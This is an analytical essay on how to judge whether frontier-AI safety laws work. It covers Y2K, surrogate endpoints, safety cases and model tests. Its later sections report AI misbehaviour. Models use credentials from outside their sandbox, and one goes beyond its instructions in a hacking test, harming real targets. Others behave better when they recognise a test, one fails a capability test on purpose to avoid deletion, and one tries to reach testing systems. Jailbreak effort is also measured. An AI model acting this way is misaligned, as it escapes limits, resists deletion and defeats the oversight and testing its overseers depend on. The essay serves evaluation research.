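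The lack of precedent makes a record without catastrophes even harder to interpret. When data are scarce, statisticians combine them with a prior, an estimate of the rate based on what they knew beforehand. A surgeon who tries a new technique can start from the death rate of the old one. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophes, and the standard priors for representing ignorance give different answers. If every yearly probability from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year is 17% after four years without one. With the Jeffreys prior, which is also common, it is 10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. For AI, that information consists mostly of test results, expert opinion and analogies. People disagree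 about these, so after four years without a catastrophe their conclusions will mostly reflect the views they started with.

The count of zero AI catastrophes also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first framework of the AI developer Anthropic, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". She objected that several models could together cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone, and that a model could contribute indirectly, through a long chain of causes. SB 53 requires only a material contribution and sets its damage threshold at $1 billion, whereas Anthropic's example was hundreds of billions.

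*The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance this year, in the largest robbery in history. That is well above California's threshold, but the theft would count as a catastrophe only if a frontier model had contributed in one of the ways the law lists, such as carrying it out without meaningful human oversight. If investigators found that one had, the simplest estimate of the catastrophe rate since ChatGPT's release would rise from zero to one every four years.

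### Disasters that leave no one to count them

Some philosophers think that the absence of past catastrophes is no evidence at all about the risk of the very worst ones. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that destroy their observers, because nobody can find such a disaster in their own past.

Their main example involves supervolcanoes. Suppose 100 planets have intelligent life, each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. After one period, we would expect 50 planets to have had no eruption, 5 to have had one and survived, and 45 to have lost all life. Only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their record. The true chance was 1 in 2, so the survivors' record understates it by a factor of 5.5.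 If eruptions were always fatal, no surviving planet would have one in its record, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already applied similar reasoning to cosmic disasters and proposed a way to bound their frequency that doesn't rely on our having survived.

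Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors on a dangerous planet do see misleadingly few eruptions, but dangerous planets rarely have survivors. Suppose people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. The chance that life survives with that history is about 72 times as high on a planet where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as on one where it is 1 in 2. Once people know there was one eruption, the chance of having survived it is 10% on either planet, so they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that they survived, and their best estimate is the frequency they observe.

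Teruji Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's rocks and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can obviously treat a long quiet history as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same geological evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude otherwise just because they could not have observed a history with a fatal eruption. He acknowledges that his answer rests on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. But the online essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that the two leading theories on that subject both reject the anthropic shadow, even though they disagree about much else.

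The replies seem more per­suasive.

This dispute matters little for AI laws, though. An incident that caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would leave plenty of people alive to record it, so the anthropic shadow could only affect estimates of extinction risk. And if Teruji Thomas is right, four years without a catastrophe still count as evidence, but only weak evidence.

### The millennium bug

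Comparison with places that did less could help show whether a rule worked or there was no danger. The best-known attempt at such a comparison concerns the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail all at once. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs run up to $500 billion. In the event, there were only scattered failures.

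Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of this money was wasted. His main evidence was that countries that had prepared far less also had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the issue. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

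Defenders of the spending replied that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin thought this absurd for Italy, and pointed out that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since old programs caused the bug. Defenders also argued that late starters had borrowed solutions from the United States. Quiggin answered that borrowing could not have replaced the device-by-device checks experts had called essential, and that if it did work, Australia should have done the same.

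Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, defends the repairs. He led Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he has a stake in the answer, as does Quiggin, who in 1999 had publicly predicted a non-event. Martyn Thomas lists faults that engineers found in time, including one at a Swedish nuclear plant, where the computers shut down the reactor when staff set the clocks forward. He also explains that late starters could catch up because suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents.

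His lecture includes spending figures for 1999 that make the comparison less stark. The United States spent about $195 per telephone line (a rough proxy for the number of computer systems), Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy therefore spent about half as much as the United States by this measure, and it also benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

The outcomes are uncertain too. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Some failures took much longer to surface. Martyn Thomas describes a program in British hospitals that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual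 number of affected babies.

The comparison supports Quiggin's view that it would have been enough to repair critical systems and fix the rest when they failed, since that is roughly what Italy did. It doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. A similar comparison for AI would be even weaker, because developers sell the same models around the world, so a country with no AI law still gets models built under California's law.

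Direct testing was more informative than the low number of failures in January 2000. In late 1998, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. Before the date arrived, then, testing had shown that this part of the danger was thousands of times smaller than people had feared.

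### What a quiet record can rule out

The absence of an AI catastrophe is evidence against predictions that one would happen soon. Suppose someone thought in late 2022 that each year carried a 50% chance of a catastrophe. Four years have now passed without one, and by their estimate the chance of that was only about 6%. Someone who put the yearly chance at 10% has much less reason to reconsider, because by their estimate the chance was about 66%.

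The absence of catastrophes can also refute predictions that are specific about what will happen and when. Before 2000, the consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of failures from the millennium bug would occur during 1999. As Quiggin pointed out, this implied about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999, so the lack of critical failures during 1999 was already a reason to expect few in 2000.

A recent AI warning is harder to test. Wilson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September 2026 essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If no swarm has taken over the internet by October 2027, that will refute any prediction that one would do so by then, but not Amodei's warning, because a swarm could have the ability without using it.

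## Can safety cases and developer frameworks be judged by their quality?

Because a record without catastrophes is weak evidence, evaluators often grade documents instead. They list what a good framework, law or safety case should contain and score how much of it they find. They can do this before a law takes effect and repeat it every year. But a company can describe weak safeguards well or strong ones poorly, so the score may not reflect how strong the safeguards are.

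### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The non-profit SaferAI has graded developer frameworks in the most detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four parts of equal weight:

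- Risk identification: whether the company looks for risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it commits to, and how it checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits.

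One researcher scored each criterion on a scale from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One criterion is whether the company states, at least qualitatively, what level of risk it would not accept. Meta got 75% for naming the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

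Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting existing practices. However, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers, and these companies may find it easier to make promises they are unlikely to have to keep soon.

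The weakest areas were these:

- Unknown risks: nine companies scored 0% on committing to look for them, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- Acceptable risk: every company scored below 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high.
- Loss of control: the median score for measures against it was 6%.
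- Targets for safeguards against misuse: no company scored above 10% on setting a measurable one, such as attackers getting past the safeguards less than 1% of the time.

These gaps also limit later evaluation. If a company never states the most risk it will accept, nobody can check whether it stayed below that level.

The ranking is less reliable than the list of gaps. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The graders also revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores don't show how often graders working separately would have agreed.

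### Grading national policy

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for governments. An evaluator collects a country's AI laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, then scores them on 25 criteria from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (fully specified).

Prabhakar and colleagues call one of their five categories "Effectiveness and Feasibility". It includes whether duties are clear, whether the regulator has staff and money, and whether anyone could detect a violation. They warn that a score in this category "is not evidence that the policy caused an outcome". They use "effectiveness" to mean good design and readiness, before anyone has observed a result. Readers who see only the score could easily miss this.

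They have not yet scored a whole country. As an illustration, they give the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 for legal force and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2. They note that Singapore's guidance may still describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute.

Some of the method's rules would improve other grading exercises. Evaluators must fix the list of documents before scoring, so that they can't add a favourable one after a bad result. They must also score separately and publish how far they agreed before discussing their differences. But the method leaves out state and regional law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope, so a default score for the United States would ignore the California, New York and Illinois laws.

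### An index that repeats its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to show change over time. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and current harms. Five of the companies also appear in the SaferAI study:

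| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The institute's own panel graded the frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two sets of marks are not independent. They still give different impressions, since a B− sounds respectable while 34% sounds like a failure. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's new framework of February 2026, which only the institute's panel could take into account, but most of it seems to depend on what each set of graders regards as full marks.

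The index's scores are only roughly comparable over time. The institute kept 35 indicators, most of the expert panel and the same grade definitions from the previous edition. But it added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. One panellist was new. Panellists also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every area.

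Small changes in grade therefore mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the institute's table because it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute still gives it a C+ elsewhere in the same edition. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss, but this was the first time xAI did not return the institute's survey, so its grade may partly reflect missing information.

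Comparing successive versions of a framework gives a more reliable trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found similar changes in wording. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anyone can confirm such a change by reading both versions, regardless of which weights a panel prefers, but the company's internal practice may not have changed with the text.

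### What a reviewer of a safety case can check

Frameworks are mostly lists of commitments, but a safety case is an argument, so a reviewer can look for the step where it fails. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that companies build safety cases into their frameworks, partly because critics find the frameworks too vague to verify. Suppose a developer argues that a new model can't help anyone cause mass deaths, and rests this on four claims:

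1. Its list of dangerous abilities is complete.
2. A model below the limits on that list could not cause such harm.
3. The model is below the limits today.
4. Improvements after release will not take it above them.

The reviewer can first check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. It does here, but it would not if the developer left out claim 2 and showed only that the model was below the limits in its own framework.

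Next, the reviewer can check the evidence for each claim. Test results might support claim 3, while claims 1 and 2 would rest mostly on expert opinion. The reviewer should also look for objections that would defeat a claim. Safety engineers call these objections defeaters. For example, the testers may have spent two days trying to draw out dangerous abilities when a determined criminal would spend months. The developer should record each objection and answer it, or admit that some doubt remains.

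Doubts add up even when every claim looks convincing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that safety claims are rarely certain, and examine how an expert could express confidence in one as a probability. If the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

So there is a 19% chance that at least one claim is false. With twenty such claims, the chance that all are true would be 36%.

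The model might still be harmless if a claim is false, but the doubt matters a great deal when the target is very low. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in ten million, the target, if the argument is sound and one in a thousand if it isn't. With a 0.19 chance that the argument is unsound, the overall chance of a disaster is about 0.19 × 0.001, or 1.9 in 10,000, which is 1,900 times the target. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so it would hardly help to estimate the risk more precisely for the case where it is right.

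The claims' independence is doubtful because they share evidence. The same experts probably supported claims 1 and 2, and claims 3 and 4 depend on the same tests. If the model hid its abilities during those tests, claims 3 and 4 could both be false.

If the four 95% figures are right, overlapping doubts raise the chance that all the claims are true from about 81% to as much as 95%, which it reaches if the claims always fail together. But a reviewer who overlooks a shared weakness has probably set all four figures too high. Suppose the reviewer assumed that the model performed at its full ability on the tests, and there is a 10% chance that it didn't. If the argument fails in that case, overall confidence drops to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 73%.

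Shared weaknesses are also dangerous when a developer offers one argument as a backup for another. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. If they depend on the same flawed test, that chance could be as high as 5%, no lower than with one argument.

### Confirmation bias and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases invite error. She advised the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster when many people were calling for safety cases, and then argued against a safety case regime in the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook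 evidence that it isn't. She said reviewers have the same bias, and may accept an argument because it sounds good.

Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the official inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and criticised a "culture of paper safety". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo the inquiry's, and concludes that a good safety case must also examine why the system might be unsafe.

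Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator, replied that the Nimrod safety case was seriously flawed and a poor basis for judging other safety cases. He thought the remedy for confirmation bias was a strong regulator who challenges the operator's argument. The British regulator did challenge operators, and had sent oil companies hundreds of written objections by 1995.

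Leveson prefers rules that prescribe a procedure, because a company that must follow set steps can't choose which evidence to present. Wilkinson answered that people who write such rules also assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. The Deepwater Horizon disaster supports him, since it happened under detailed rules of this kind.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher who replied to Leveson on the mailing list, saw no reason why properly made safety cases should be worse than prescriptive rules. But he doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, made them properly and consistently. He suggested experiments to test which errors reviewers catch.

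The bias is likely to be a bigger problem for AI, because Wilkinson's remedy requires a regulator who can reject a safety case, and none of the four AI laws provides one. Leveson also objected that the United States had only about 60 inspectors for 3,500 offshore installations, while Norway had about 100 for 105. This objection seems weaker for AI, because few models exceed the laws' compute thresholds and a regulator would have far fewer systems to review. It would still have to find reviewers who understand the models and are willing to work for a government salary.

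### What a good grade can miss

Companies don't always follow their own documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish test results, although it had committed in its framework to share them. SB 53 now allows fines for breaking a framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make vaguer ones. Public grading may partly offset the incentive to be vague, because precise commitments score higher.

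A company that keeps every promise may still have safeguards that don't work. It could earn a good SaferAI score by defining thresholds, even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or by hiring auditors, even if they lack the expertise to find problems. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, since they assess whether a company describes a process, not how well the process works. The Future of Life Institute includes some test results, but one of its reviewers regarded passing those tests as little more than "basic functionality".

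A company that wrote down what it already did also gets the same grade as one that rebuilt its safety programme, so the grade can't show whether the document changed anything. Comparing the grades of companies in different places can't show the effect of a law either. Mistral, the only European company in the institute's index, came last with 0.33. This is poor evidence against the EU's AI Act, because American companies must also comply with it when they offer their models in Europe.

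It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has affected Anthropic's safety documents. In December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, the company published a "Frontier Compliance Framework". The name and date suggest that the law prompted it. Yet Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, so the new document may have added little. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally from the voluntary policy and published a long explanation. SB 53 had just begun to require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which may have prompted the explanation, but Anthropic might have published one anyway.

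## Can measurements of model capabilities and behaviour stand in for outcomes?

Testers can find out whether a developer's safeguards work by attacking the model, but nobody can tell from the developer's framework alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advised lawmakers to use simulations and adversarial tests as evidence instead of relying only on harms that have already occurred. It also noted that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science.

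Evaluators of an AI law can't count catastrophes, so they would like to use such tests instead. Medical researchers have long substituted one measurement for another, sometimes with discouraging results.

### Heart drugs that improved the measurement

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed, then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

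In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal heart rhythms.

The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict test for one in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

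P(harm | measurement, treatment) = P(harm | measurement)

In other words, the whole effect of the treatment on harm must run through the measurement. In simplified form:

effect on harm = (effect on the measurement × harm per unit of the measurement) + effect by other routes

A surrogate is reliable only if the last term is zero or close to zero. In CAST, that term was large enough to more than double the death rate.

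AI rules could also affect outcomes in other ways. Suppose a law leads a developer to make its chatbot refuse more questions about pathogens, and the developer funds this by cutting the team that protects the model's weights. The refusal rate would rise, but a thief who stole the weights could remove the refusals altogether.

Medical researchers can check a surrogate by running trials that record both the surrogate and deaths. This is impossible for AI catastrophes, so no AI measurement is a validated surrogate in the medical sense. Researchers have to link AI measurements to harm by reasoning about how the harm would occur and by running experiments that test some of the steps leading to it.

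### What a rule could change

AI measurements differ in how directly a safety rule could affect them:

| Measurement | What testers learn | How a rule could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | Mostly by delaying a model or limiting what it learns |
| Propensity evaluation | How often a model behaves in an unwanted way when it has the opportunity | By making developers train the model differently or hold it back |
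| Safeguard test | How much effort an attacker needs to get past the protections | By making developers strengthen filters, refusals and monitoring |
| User trial | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | By the same means as safeguards, if the trial leaves them on |

**Capability.** Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure hacking ability. It had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it planted none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

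| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was watching the network, which had no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since the models may be able to do more than the test required.

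The result is alarming, but it is hardly evidence against SB 53. The law sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so even perfect compliance could have left the scores unchanged. Capability tests mostly measure the hazard that safeguards have to contain. Suppose a new model triples the harm that attackers could do if they got past the safeguards, while better safeguards halve their chance of getting past. The risk still rises by half, but it would have tripled without the better safeguards. An evaluator would have to measure both capability and safeguards to see that the safeguards helped and that the risk rose anyway.

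In a few cases, a capability score can be direct evidence of a rule's effect. For example, if a law led developers to remove dangerous biology from their training data, a lower score on a biology test would be the intended effect.

**Propensity.** Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and counted the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

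The fall from 39% is large, and developers can change this behaviour through training. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% probably means nothing, since even with 1,000 scenarios for each model it would be a difference of only two scenarios. Even a low rate can produce many failures when use is heavy. If AI agents met a similar opportunity a million times a year and behaved as Mythos 5.2 did in the test, they would take it about 31,000 times.

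**Safeguards.** UK AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

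Developers more often report the share of requests that a model refuses. On its own set of attempts to obtain help with hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a clear improvement, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give:

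1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get past the model than others and attackers learn from each failure. Time to a universal jailbreak is a more relevant measure, because it reflects how much effort a skilled person needs to get past the safeguard. Needing seven hours would deter a curious teenager, but perhaps not a group that has spent months planning an attack.

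**Help to real users.** A model can answer biology exam questions without enabling anyone to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks in a physical laboratory that resembled steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

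This trial comes closer to measuring harm than any benchmark does, because it measured what people managed to do. But so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a substantial effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of success rates, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

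The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, with models that developers have since replaced several times. Models that scored highly on biology tests did not give beginners a large advantage in the lab at that time. We can't infer from this whether current models would, or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

### Models that recognise a test

Kasirzadeh treats a developer framework as a way of measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe, from things people can observe, such as test scores. She separates reliability, whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether they measure the right thing. Measurements can be reliable without being valid, like those from a bathroom scale that shows the same weight whoever stands on it.

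Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the validity of these measurements. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could give the same reassuring result every time, even if it behaves differently outside tests.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model's written output may also understate how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, cites a test in which Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor.

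A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently as a result. Anthropic therefore also looked inside its models for signs that this awareness had shaped a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

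A rough calculation shows why that estimate matters. Suppose awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave perfectly in some of the sandbox scenarios, and all of the 3.1% came from the rest:

- If awareness shaped its behaviour in 43% of scenarios, the rate in the remaining 57% was 3.1 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5.4%.
- If it shaped its behaviour in 96% of scenarios, the rate in the remaining 4% was 3.1 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78%.

Mythos 5.2 is still far better behaved than Mythos 5 in the first case, but it might be worse in the second. The three percentages come from different tests, so neither answer estimates what the model would do in ordinary use. The first seems closer to the truth, because it uses the figure for awareness that affected a choice. But evaluators shouldn't have to guess which case applies, because the apparent twelvefold improvement could be a deterioration.

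In experiments reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a model engaged in more covert harmful behaviour when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased that awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

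Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to examine whether the model could be defended on the grounds that it thought everything was simulated. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Their paper recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

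Bad behaviour in a test reveals something about a model, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test. Capability tests have a similar problem, because a high score earned without cheating proves that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't rule it out. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

High scores need checking because models sometimes cheat. A setup error made one UK AISI test impossible to solve, and a model taking it tried to reach the institute's testing systems through an outside service. The institute used an automated monitor to search for cheating, and warns that there may be more cases than it counted.

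More realistic tests would help, but models are also getting better at telling tests apart from ordinary work. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators designing tests should assume a model may understand its situation and reason strategically about it. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check whether a test would still be informative in that case.

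A more direct method is to find the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the bad behaviour stays rare, the model's awareness of being tested is less likely to explain why it was rare. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. The unredacted documents that Illinois auditors will see are no substitute for that access.

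### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't measure changes in capability once every model passes it, or while every model fails it. In April 2026, UK AISI's hardest published network simulation had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. The institute then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, which it expected to last. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it.

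The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and the next generation. We can infer that ability increased, but not by how much, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed narrowly. The institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Counting completed steps gives a finer scale. On the April simulation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, which is more informative than its count of three complete solutions.

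Tests with a wide range of difficulty stay useful for longer as models improve. The security company Irregular gave 226 hacking challenges to two generations of models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), so the test can still measure further gains.

Capability tests need recent material as well as difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, an evaluator who relied on the original test would overestimate the model's ability to exploit recent flaws.

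Safeguard tests become outdated in the same way. A filter that blocks every attack on an old list gets a perfect score, no matter how weak it is against newer attacks.

### Tests that the developer chooses

Much of the public evidence about AI models comes from tests that their developers designed or selected. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on new tests. OpenAI may well be right, but a company that chooses the tests and which results to publish can make a model look better without falsifying anything.

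Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a new model that is really no better than the old one. If each has a 5% chance of showing an apparent improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A developer that published only its favourable test results could mislead readers even if those results were accurate. The remedy is to name the tests in advance and publish all the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

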